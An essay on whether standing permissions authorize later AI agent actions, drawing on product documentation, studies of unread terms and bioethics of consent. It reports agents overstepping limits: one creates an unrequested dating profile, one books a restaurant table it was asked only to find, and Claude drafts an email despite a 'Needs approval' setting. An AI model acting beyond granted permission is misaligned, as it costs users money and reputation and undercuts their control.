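# Can consent given in advance authorize what an AI agent later does?

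## What do people agree to when they set up an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through tools such as email, files, browsers and payments. A person setting one up accepts the provider's terms, connects a few accounts, picks a permission setting and then leaves the agent to work. Together these steps amount to a standing authorization, a permission that a person gives once and means to cover later actions. The agent may then take hundreds of actions that its user never thought about, which raises the question of whether the earlier permission covers them. Lawyers and philosophers have long asked the same question about human agents and their principals, the people they act for.

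An AI agent made a dating profile for Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, though he had not asked for one. The news agency AFP reported this mild example of the problem in February 2026, and The Star's *Hot bots* carries the full story. Luo had set up OpenClaw, an agent that people download, connect to a language model and message over WhatsApp or Telegram. He wanted an assistant and was curious what it could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where agents post to one another, and other platforms. The agent created his profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents flirt for their owners, and began screening potential dates. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

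It is unclear whether he agreed to it. AFP paraphrases his instruction, so the exact wording is unknown. If he did mention other platforms, a dating site for agents is arguably one of them, and his words may well have covered more than he intended.

### How one sentence becomes many actions

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The language model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the values it needs, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. Ordinary software reads the call, runs it and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then writes the next call. A user who types one sentence asking an agent to join a website might set off a dozen calls, including ones to open the page,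 fill in the name, write the biography, upload a photograph and press the button.

Permission controls along this path can refuse to run a call, hold it until the user approves it, or pass it to a second model for review. But the calls look much the same whether the site is a discussion forum or a dating service, and agents routinely fill in forms. Luo objected to the profile because of its purpose, which a list of permitted tools does not capture.

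### The layers of permission

The outermost layer is the terms of service, usually a clickwrap, which a user accepts by clicking a button or box, whether or not they have read it. These terms mostly concern the user's own conduct. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*, for example, bars people from using ChatGPT's agent to automate stock trades, or to make automated decisions about credit, housing or employment without human involvement. A user who read that policy closely would learn what OpenAI forbids, but not what the agent will do, such as whether it will send an email. Agents can also accept terms themselves. xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, a guide to the company's personal agent, lists accepting legal terms as a sensitive action, alongside production changes and deleting data. An agent that joins a site for its user presumably accepts the site's terms before any person has had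 a chance to read them.

Agents commonly connect to a person's mail or calendar through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account at another without learning the password. The user signs in with the provider, reviews a list of requested access and approves it. The provider then issues a token, a digital key that covers certain categories of access, called scopes, such as reading mail or sending it. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the requested services and permissions, and warns that some providers let them include related services in the same authorization. A person connecting a calendar may therefore also approve access to files.

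The scope list is more concrete than anything in the terms, but it leaves out nearly everything about the particular case. A scope for sending mail covers both a birthday greeting and a letter of resignation, sent to anyone at any hour. The list also doesn't determine by itself what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that the practical boundary for the company's business agents depends on permissions in the source system, app scopes, the actions that administrators have enabled and the way the agent signs in. An employee looking at a connection screen can see perhaps one of these.

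Access can also outlast the purpose someone granted it for. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing an app's permission does not revoke access already granted at the provider; the user has to disconnect the account. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the earlier permissions, but an old session kept its permissions whenever they reopened it.

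Standing rules come closer to the user's own wishes. A standing rule says that a kind of action is always allowed, never allowed, or allowed only if the agent asks first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, an allow rule lets the agent use a given tool without manual approval, according to Anthropic's documentation. Grok Bot has "Ask first" rules, which always bring up an approval card, and clicking "Always allow" on a card can save a matching rule, according to xAI. A rule saved by that click deserves some suspicion, because the user may have only wanted to get past one interruption, but the rule also applies to later actions.

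Rules can also be much broader than they look. In Claude Code, the rule "Bash(python:*)" lets the agent run any command that begins with "python" in Bash, which is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A Python program can delete files, upload them or launch other programs, so Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. A programmer who freely chooses this rule may not realize that it allows much more than the use of one programming language.

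Approval modes settle when the software stops to ask. OpenAI lists four for apps connected to ChatGPT, though not every user has all of them:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads app information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves those actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
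- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts for supported actions.

A user who picks the low-risk setting agrees to a category that OpenAI defines. The company gives examples of actions that may need additional review, such as sending messages, editing or deleting files, making purchases and sharing health or financial information. These examples help, but because OpenAI says only that such actions "may" need review, users still have to learn from experience which emails do.

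A setting's label can also mislead. In their walkthrough of five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The tool call was tagged as exempt from approval, and when they asked why it had gone ahead, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. The agent used Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for comparable actions. Creating a draft is a minor action, and both products may have changed since June. Still, a person who selects "Needs approval" has agreed to let the software act only after asking, and in this case Claude did not ask.

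The last layer is the request itself, the only one in which the user describes what they actually want done. Users name a goal and leave the means open, which is most of the reason to have an agent, but they also leave open where the agent should stop. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) describes how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, leaving Yeh with a $200 cancellation fee. A human assistant would know the difference between finding a reservation and booking one, or would at least know to ask. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organization EqualAI, takes the case from press reports and is arguing for tighter permissions, but the facts are simple enough that her framing makes little difference to the example.

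### Consent, understanding and authorization

An AI agent's action runs when no layer of the software stops it, but this doesn't mean the user agreed to it. Three terms help to make this distinction clear.

Consent is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, driving away in someone's car is borrowing rather than theft if the owner consents. The scope of consent is the set of actions it makes permissible, which is not necessarily related to the OAuth scopes on a connection screen. Blanket consent is a standing authorization with no meaningful limit on the kind, size, purpose or duration of the actions it covers.

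Understanding means knowing what one is permitting and roughly what could follow from it. People often consent with only partial understanding, as most surgical patients do.

Authorization gives someone the power to act in another person's name, so that the orders they place and the promises they make count as that person's own. Someone who lets a neighbor in to water the plants has consented to the visit but hasn't authorized the neighbor to sell the house. Engineers also use "authorization" in a narrower sense, for the check that a token or setting allows a call to run, which is better called "technical permission."

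Suppose a woman connects her email account to an agent to get a summary of her unread messages each morning. The connection also allows the agent to send email, and her approval mode lets routine replies through. When a recruiter writes to her, the agent politely replies that she is not looking for a new job. The reply passes every technical check, since the token is valid, the scope includes sending, and no rule forbids a reply. But she agreed to summaries, and nothing she did amounts to agreeing that the agent should turn down work on her behalf. Vogel states the general principle that permission to read an inbox "should not automatically become permission to send emails in your name".

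A system can also withhold technical permission for an action the user has plainly authorized. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a common form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. There may be good reasons for such a refusal, but they are unrelated to whether the user consented.

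### How much people grant in practice

The best available figures, from Claude Code, suggest that many users give their agents very broad permissions. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules such as "Bash(python:*)", but does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. Depending on which it means, either almost half or about a quarter of all users had given the agent almost unrestricted access to the shell. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

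The 62% should be read with care because it includes both people who switched off every check and people who once got tired of confirming a harmless command. The 25% is better evidence of blanket consent, since starting a session in bypass mode is about as close to that as a settings menu allows. Anthropic published the figures to support a product change, but that is hardly a reason to doubt the counts.

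A bigger limitation is that users of a command-line coding tool are mostly developers. They know what a shell is, many keep their work under version control and can undo a bad edit, and some run agents on machines where little can go wrong. When they grant broad permissions, it may be a risk they have considered. Someone who connects a family email account has fewer ways to undo a mistake and probably less sense of what the setting covers, but might also be more cautious. The Claude Code figures can't establish whether such a person would grant broader or narrower permissions than a developer, though they do show that technical knowledge does not by itself lead people to grant narrow ones.

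Anthropic does not apply all of these grants as written. On August 14, 2026, it began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a permission checker (a model that decides in the user's place whether an action may run) replaces most permission prompts. Claude Code also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code until the user switches to another mode. This is probably a sensible precaution, but it means Anthropic has judged a rule the user wrote to be a poor guide to what should happen. For users who had never picked a mode, the permissions in force changed through a notice and a new default, without a new decision on their part.

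### The settings of one consumer agent

Consumer agents now come with more elaborate controls than OpenClaw gave Luo. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, in September 2026. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users choose which apps to connect, set goals and define what their dots may do on their own. They can also write "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also has such controls. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* describes settings that let users give Muse access to their email without letting it send messages, and prompts that appear before sensitive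 actions such as purchases.

Consent requirements are strictest for payments. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (November 2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The user therefore consents to a single purchase knowing its main terms, which leaves very little to interpret. This process is also meant to loosen, since OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time.

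Outside of purchases, much still depends on standing permissions. A dating profile need not cost anything, so a payment check would not have helped Luo. A rule against creating accounts would have, but he had no reason to think of writing one. He might have seen an approval prompt because the action affected another service, or a checker might have allowed the profile as something he had requested, because his instruction mentioned other platforms. More settings give people more ways to say what they want, but they still have to say it before they know what the agent will do. This leaves open when a permission given once authorizes a later action that the person never considered.

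## Do people understand the notices and terms they accept?

It is fairer to hold people to the results of a standing authorization if they knew roughly what it allowed when they gave it. Since about 2007, researchers have tested how well people understand software licenses, privacy policies and phone permissions, and have found poor understanding. Almost none of this work involves AI agents, so it also matters how far the findings apply to them.

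### How many people open the terms

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

"Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?" tested the informed-minority hypothesis, a common argument in law and economics for leaving standard contracts alone. According to the hypothesis, a few careful buyers can protect everyone, because a company that offers all its customers the same terms will lose the careful ones if the terms are bad. The study found that only one or two software shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement, which is probably too few to have that effect. Users of AI agents would get less protection from such a minority, because careful readers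 might push a provider to improve its terms but can't change the permissions another user has granted or the request he typed.

Browsing records don't show how much people understand of the pages they open. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. One clause in its terms of service let it share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and another took the user's first-born child as payment. The students could skip the privacy policy by clicking a "quick join" button, and 74% did. They could not skip the terms of service, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that takes about 16 minutes to read. Of the students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the two clauses.

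Undergraduates may be unusually careless, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, recruited through an online survey panel. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney. The privacy policy was skipped by 77.6% of participants, and 83.4% accepted the 4,741-word terms of service. Half spent 32 seconds or less on the terms. When asked about any concerns, four people mentioned the kidney. In a companion survey, participants reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that only ask people whether they read.

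The NameDrop figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Participants thought they were evaluating a new site, and the instructions told the older group that their accounts could be deleted afterward, so they had little reason to be careful. The study also counted people as having missed the kidney clause if they didn't bring it up, even if they had seen it and taken it for a joke. It is unclear why most of the 83 older participants who rejected the terms did so. But the reading times are still good evidence that the terms went largely unread, since nobody reads 4,741 words in half a minute.

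### The cost of reading everything

People might have a good reason not to read. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. The calculation is simple:

hours per year = policies per year × words per policy ÷ words per minute ÷ 60

The number of policies is the hardest input to estimate. Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, had weekly and monthly counts of the sites people visited, but no annual ones. From the monthly counts, McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average user visited 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying these by 12 would count a site again each month that someone returned to it, so they scaled the totals down using the overlap between weeks. At work, for example, people visited 25 sites a week,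 which would make 100 in four weeks if there were no repeats. The monthly count was only 66, so the factor for work is 0.66. The same method gives 0.74 for home.

- At work: 59 × 12 × 0.66 = 467 sites a year.
- At home: 112 × 12 × 0.74 = 995 sites a year.
- Together: 1,462 sites, each with a policy to read.

The estimate uses a typical policy length of 2,514 words, based on the privacy policies of 75 popular sites. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education, one policy takes about 10 minutes to read. Reading 1,462 of them would therefore take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. The estimate ranges from 181 hours, assuming shorter policies and fewer sites, to 304 hours, assuming longer policies and more sites. Skimming each policy enough to answer one basic question would still take 154 hours a year.

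People don't need to read every policy. McDonald and Cranor point out that someone who worries only about credit card theft can ignore the policy of any site that doesn't ask for a card number, and that sites with the same owner may share a policy. But 250 words a minute is a fast reading speed for legal prose, and policies have become much longer. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the privacy policies and terms of service of 70 digital services. Reading both documents takes at least an hour for 57 of the services and at least two hours for 34. Those of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, total 123,049 words and take about ten hours to read.

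Economists call it rational ignorance when someone chooses not to learn something because the effort would outweigh the likely benefit. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure time at a quarter of the average wage, or $4.48 an hour in 2008, so the ten minutes a reader at home spent on a policy were worth about 75 cents. If reading it has a one in 1,000 chance of saving her from a $500 loss, the expected benefit is 50 cents, and she is better off not reading. If reading takes two hours per service, her time is worth about $9, and the case for skipping it is much stronger.

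AI agents change both the benefit of reading terms and the time it takes. An agent that can spend money and send email could cause much larger losses, which makes reading more worthwhile. But reading helps only if the user learns something that would change her decision, and the terms for agents contain little about what the agent will do. The number of policies may also no longer depend on how much the user browses, because an agent can visit dozens of sites in an afternoon, each with its own terms. Reading them all would take longer than doing the task by hand.

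### Whether better presentation helps

A common response is to make terms easier to find, shorter or clearer. Making them easier to find seems to achieve little. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used browsing data on software shoppers to compare license agreements displayed more and less prominently. Prominence had little effect on how many people read them. The few shoppers who did read a license were just as likely to buy the software when its terms were one-sided.

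Shortening the terms has a more mixed record. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) had 257 undergraduates register on a music website built for the study. Some saw the full terms, adapted from those of iTunes, while others saw a bullet-point summary with a link to the full version. The summary raised the average score on a comprehension quiz from 57% to 69%, where guessing would have given about 43%. Telling students that these terms differed from other companies' terms added about a minute of reading time but did little for quiz scores, apparently because the document was still too long to absorb.

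Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, randomly varied the format of the privacy notice in a survey about risky sexual behavior, where most people would presumably want to know who sees their answers. The best available simplification techniques had little or no effect on whether respondents understood the notice, how much they disclosed or what rights they thought they had. Clearer wording may not help much either. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, showed large samples of Americans short excerpts from the policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Many people read the excerpts closely, but it made little difference whether the wording was explicit or vague.

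It is unclear why Plaut and Bartlett got a better result. Their students read a short list and took a quiz soon afterward, which are nearly ideal conditions. The result suggests that cutting material works better than rewording it, but even after a gain of 12 points, students got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mostly students, as they looked at a 2,000-word privacy policy. Each participant saw plain scrolling text, collapsible sections, or collapsible sections with one-sentence previews. The layout changed where they looked and how much they liked the page, but not their scores on a knowledge check, which averaged 63%. With only about 16 people per layout, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. People who looked at the text longer tended to answer more questions correctly,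 whatever the layout.

In the other study, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) tested people's understanding before they decided. They asked 293 parents of children aged three to eight to imagine deciding whether their child could use a learning website. The parents read its privacy policy in one of six formats and then had to answer at least five of six questions correctly to pass. Of those who saw plain text, 17% passed, and the median reading time was ten seconds. Of those who also saw a slideshow of the main terms, with at least five seconds on each slide, 42% passed, and the median reading time was 70 seconds.

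The evidence for this apparent improvement is weaker than the two percentages suggest. Average scores did not differ significantly across the six formats. After correction for multiple comparisons, the slideshow reliably beat only one other format, and that format wasn't the plain text. Parents in the slideshow group who failed had to review the slides and try again, and 22 of the 48 still hadn't passed after the second attempt. A company that accepted consent only from people who passed would have turned away almost half of these parents, which may be why companies don't do it.

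Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their score. Under those formats, 107 of the 110 parents who failed consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Understanding the policy made almost no difference to the decision, perhaps because the terms were acceptable or because the website was imaginary. Most parents also believed they had understood the policy, and 85% of responses to the survey items on reading and understanding it were positive.

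Design has a much clearer effect on what people click. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a license agreement, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. Polite requests and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, probably because these dialogs looked less like the boxes people had learned to click through. The results are more striking because people who install a privacy tool presumably care about privacy more than most.

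*Designing Consent* (Lin, January 2026) reports a field experiment on cookie banners. People accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the banner did not steer them, and putting options behind extra clicks strongly affected their choices. A provider can probably get most users to accept an agent's broadest permissions, but getting them to understand those permissions will be much harder.

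### Permission screens on Android

The closest precedent for connecting an account to an AI agent is the screen that Android phones used to show before an app was installed. It listed what the app could use, such as the camera, contacts or text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Later versions of Android let people grant permissions individually.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested in 2011 whether people paid attention to this screen. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Among the people they watched, 4 of 24 looked, also 17%, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. Another ten knew the screen existed but didn't look at it, and the remaining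 ten had never noticed it. Two of those ten thought it contained legal terms of use, so they had ignored it.

The list was short, so its length can't explain this, but familiarity might. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning at the time, and three participants volunteered that they used to look at the warnings but had stopped.

Few people understood the permissions even when they read them. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. Android listed one of the permissions, "directly call phone numbers", under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly answered that the app could place calls, but 27 thought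 it could charge purchases to their credit card, apparently because they read the heading and guessed the rest.

An agent's connection screen also uses short labels for broad categories, so people probably make similar mistakes there. A more hopeful result is that most respondents realized that permission to read text messages did not include permission to send them, a distinction that matters just as much for an agent's access to email. But none of the 54 people who answered that question correctly identified that the permission covered both sent and received messages.

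Felt and colleagues did not consider the screen a complete failure. One in five of the people they interviewed could describe a time when permissions led them to cancel an installation. They suggested that this minority could warn everyone else through user reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before installing an app. This version of the informed-minority argument is better because careful users only have to warn other people, not put pressure on the company. It should partly work for agents too. A reviewer can report that an assistant tends to book tables without asking, but can't tell readers what it will do with their own mailboxes and instructions.

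### Why people accept, and what applies to agents

There are at least four explanations for why people click to accept terms. They may not read the terms, may not understand them, may not care, or may have no real alternative. These explanations have different remedies and don't all apply equally well to AI agents.

Before building their music website, Plaut and Bartlett asked 182 students whether they read click-through agreements and, if not, why. Nearly a third of the non-readers said the agreements were too long, and about 30% said they were all the same. Almost a fifth said they had no choice, and similar numbers called the terms irrelevant or didn't care. Very few said the terms were too hard to understand. But iTunes users in the sample got only two of six questions about its terms right on average, and those who claimed to read such agreements did no better than the rest. All the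 students attended one American university, and older or less educated people might complain more about legal language. Still, it seems that people often fail to understand terms without realizing it.

An agent's terms of service are as long and dull as any others, so people's failure to read such documents clearly carries over to them. It carries over less clearly to permission settings, because an approval mode takes a few seconds to read and the user has to pick one or leave the default in place. The Android results suggest that people ignore short notices too, but nobody has yet published a comparable study of how many users read the permission screens of consumer agents.

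A lack of alternatives is a weaker explanation for what people accept with agents than it was with apps. Users still have to accept the provider's terms or go without the agent, but they can often choose which accounts to connect and which actions need their approval. Android users in 2011 had to accept every permission or give up the app. The software doesn't force developers to write a rule that lets Claude Code run almost any command, though narrower settings do mean more interruptions.

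Someone who ignores an agent's terms may still care a great deal about an email sent in her name, so her indifference to the terms is poor evidence that she would accept whatever the agent does. Many people may really not care whether a website shares their data with advertisers, since the harm is distant and they may never hear about it. An agent's mistakes, like Luo's dating profile or Yeh's restaurant booking, are often more personal and easier to notice.

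Lack of understanding is the problem that changes the most with AI agents. Ma and colleagues could write a quiz about their privacy policy because the policy contained the answers. A parent who got a question wrong could reread the passage and learn what the site would do with her child's data. Nobody could write the same quiz for an AI agent, because what it does next month will depend on what the user asks, what arrives in her inbox, which websites it visits and perhaps a newer version of the model. The provider can tell her that the agent may send email, but it doesn't know that the agent will turn down a recruiter on a particular Tuesday. Even if she understood all the terms, she would know only the kinds of action she had allowed. Whether that is enough for valid consent is a philosophical question that a better notice can't settle.

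*Read But Not Understood?*, a law review article on homeowners insurance, notes that people who read standard contracts often struggle to understand their terms and implications, and that researchers have studied this much less than whether people read them at all. A homeowners policy at least states in advance whether it covers burst pipes, even though neither the homeowner nor the insurer knows which pipe will burst. The user of an agent is usually worse off, because a permission to send email doesn't specify in advance which emails the agent may send.

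## Can consent be valid without understanding?

Medical research has the same problem as clickwrap. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of Americans in cancer trials in which 29% wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already been proved the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Nobody stopped the trials, so either much research goes ahead without valid consent, or valid consent takes less understanding than the official codes of research ethics suggest. Philosophers have defended both views, and what the reading studies show about AI agents depends on which is right.

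### What consent does

Valid consent releases someone from a duty. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define it as consent that successfully waives a right. The waiver is usually precise. In an example from their later article, Yusef tells Shannon that she may kiss him. She no longer has a duty not to kiss him, but everyone else still does, and she still may not cut his hair. She may kiss him now or very soon, but would have to ask again tomorrow.

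Whether consent is valid is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame. If a patient misunderstands his doctor's request and says yes, his consent is invalid, but a doctor who had no reason to suspect the mistake may have done nothing wrong by going ahead. Similarly, the provider of an AI agent could reasonably believe that a user agreed to something when she did not.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, argues that valid consent should not always require full understanding. People need protection from what others might do to them, and too low a standard for valid consent would remove it. But they also need to be able to relax that protection in order to deal with others in valuable ways, which too high a standard would prevent. Much of the value of an AI agent comes from not having to think about each thing it does, so a very high standard would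 remove most of the reason for having one.

### How much a person has to understand

Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) treats informed consent as autonomous authorization, which requires a substantial understanding of what one is authorizing. As Dougherty summarizes the view, the person must understand the action's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. This understanding can come from any source, so a surgeon who needs her own appendix out may already know enough to give informed consent.

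On this view, someone who accepts terms without reading them hasn't autonomously authorized what the terms contain. But she may still have authorized what her agent does, because she could have learned what it can do with her mail, and how it tends to go wrong, from a review or a month of using it. The reading studies didn't measure that kind of knowledge.

Gutmann Koch (2024), writing in the *Cardozo Law Review*, also puts understanding first. She argues that medical law should place less emphasis on technical disclosure requirements and make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

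Millum and Bromwich disagree. Their main argument compares two cases in which a researcher tells a volunteer that an experimental drug has risks A and B and may have others nobody knows about. The drug also has risk C. In the first case, the researcher does not know about C, and the volunteer's consent seems valid. In the second, she knows about C but does not tell him, and his consent seems invalid. The volunteer understood the same things in both cases, so the difference in validity must come from what the researcher did.

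They conclude that disclosure and understanding have separate purposes. Disclosure stops one person from controlling another's decision by withholding information. A researcher must therefore disclose what she knows if she has reason to think it relevant and judges that the volunteer would reasonably expect to hear it. The volunteer needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. If a patient says yes to a request to draw his blood because he misheard it as a question about traffic, he hasn't consented.

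This seems right as an argument against requiring people to understand everything they ought to be told. It is less convincing as proof that they needn't understand any risks, because the volunteer in both cases already had a fair grasp of the risk. He knew he was taking an experimental drug that might have unknown dangers.

If Millum and Bromwich are right, skipping the terms mostly leaves consent intact, since nearly everyone knows what clicking "Agree" does. Misreading a permission is more serious, because the Android users who thought that "directly call phone numbers" let an app charge their credit cards didn't know what they were being asked to permit. On this view, Felt and colleagues' small study of permission labels is more worrying than the much larger studies of unread licenses. Millum and Bromwich also argue that researchers risk exercising illegitimate control if they keep communicating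 in ways they know don't work when better ones are available. The same presumably applies to software companies, although the evidence that better methods exist is limited.

Dougherty takes a position in between. If people choose not to read terms of reasonable length, they take responsibility for their own ignorance, and their consent is valid. This covers a short permission screen but probably not documents that take two hours to read. People must also understand some facts for their consent to be valid, whatever the other side has done to explain them. These are chiefly the major risks and benefits and the fact that alternatives exist.

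In the example, a refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic could pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first. The medic and the refugee share no language. Using gestures, the medic conveys only the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything possible to explain, but Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up isn't valid consent, because the refugee knows nothing about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead.

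Millum and Bromwich handle high stakes differently. They imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. They say Billy may understand enough to give valid consent, but the doctor also has a professional duty to help him decide well, and with stakes this high she should make sure he understands the risks. In a hospital, the two accounts therefore have much the same practical result. For an AI agent they might not, because it is far from clear that a software company owes its users a doctor's duty of care. Without that duty, their minimal view leaves an inattentive user with little protection, while on Dougherty's account she hasn't validly consented to a major risk she knew nothing about. This is a reason to be careful about borrowing the minimal view from medicine, though it doesn't show that Dougherty is right.

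### Consent under a description

A user who understands the permission she gives may still not have agreed to everything that follows from it. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people always consent to an action under some description. Philosophers call such attitudes referentially opaque. A man can want to meet the author of a novel without wanting to meet his landlady, even if his landlady wrote it. Similarly, someone who consents to an action as described doesn't automatically consent to its logical implications, consequences or more specific features. If a patient agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean, O'Neill says, she hasn't consented to receiving the bad news. O'Neill concludes that because people properly consent to "rather little", consent can justify rather little.

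Manson and O'Neill's *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) treats consent as a waiver. The patient waives certain norms, such as the one against cutting people open, for a particular purpose, and all other norms stay in force. According to Dougherty, Manson and O'Neill also think that valid consent requires successful communication, so the patient must understand what the doctor has to disclose. By that standard, communication fails when almost nobody reads the terms. Even if everyone read them, it would still be unclear what the agent would later do, because a permission to manage email describes its actions only in the most general terms.

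Suppose a man tells his agent to tidy his inbox, and it permanently deletes 3,000 old messages, including the only copy of a letter from his late father. He consented to tidying, but permanent deletion is a more specific way of tidying, and the loss of the letter is a consequence of it. On O'Neill's account, his consent therefore doesn't automatically extend to either. This seems right.

Suppose instead that the agent only moves a shoe shop's newsletter into a folder called "Shopping". This is also more specific than anything the man agreed to. If consent never covered more specific descriptions, the agent would have overstepped here too, and nobody could ask an assistant to do anything, since every real action has details that the request left out. O'Neill says only that consent doesn't transfer automatically, so it may still cover some details. Her point is therefore more useful for rejecting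 the argument that the man agreed to deleting because deleting is a kind of tidying. It is less useful for sorting the actions he permitted from those he didn't.

Context largely determines what a person has agreed to. Millum and Bromwich note that a patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has agreed to a thin needle in the arm and the loss of a small amount of blood. A nurse who took two full pints and then reminded him that he had agreed would be deliberately misconstruing the request. Permanently deleting 3,000 messages seems similar to taking the two pints, because it goes well beyond what people normally mean by tidying and the user can't get the messages back.

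O'Neill also warns against treating silence as consent. People fail to object when they don't notice, don't understand, or fear the consequences of objecting. A user who keeps working after a notice about a new default setting may have accepted the setting, or she may just have closed the notice to get on with her work.

### Whose meaning counts

Context helps less when the two parties understand the same words differently. One view is that the consent-giver's intention determines the scope of consent. Dougherty describes a version in which people consent to the actions they think they are consenting to. Millum and Bromwich defend another view, that the scope depends on what the two parties successfully communicate.

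Millum and Bromwich describe a patient, Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the kind used for blood tests, but the doctor means a much wider one, which Vincent would have refused if he had known. Millum and Bromwich say that his consent depends on what he took the word "needle" to include, not on the needle he pictured. If he took it to mean any medical needle, he consented to the wide one, however much it surprises him. If he took it to mean only a hypodermic, he did not, because the consent covers only the overlap between what the doctor meant and what he understood.

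Jack Luo told OpenClaw to join Moltbook and other platforms. If he meant sites like Moltbook, his consent didn't cover the dating profile on either account. If he meant any site the agent could find, his consent arguably did cover it, even though he never pictured a dating site. The two accounts disagree mainly when someone intends to permit more than he communicates. When he privately intends to permit less than he communicates, both accounts agree that he hasn't consented to the rest, and the other party can at most claim an honest mistake.

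The communication account is hard to apply to AI agents because it needs a second party who understands the request. Nobody at the provider reads it, and it is debatable whether a language model understands anything in the relevant sense. That leaves only the user's own understanding to set the limits, and after a bad result she could easily conclude that she had never meant to allow it. A fairer standard might be what a sensible assistant would have taken her words to mean, which is close to how the law treats human agents. This standard would still protect the man with the inbox, but it would hold a user to a broad instruction if she gave no hint of the limit she had in mind.

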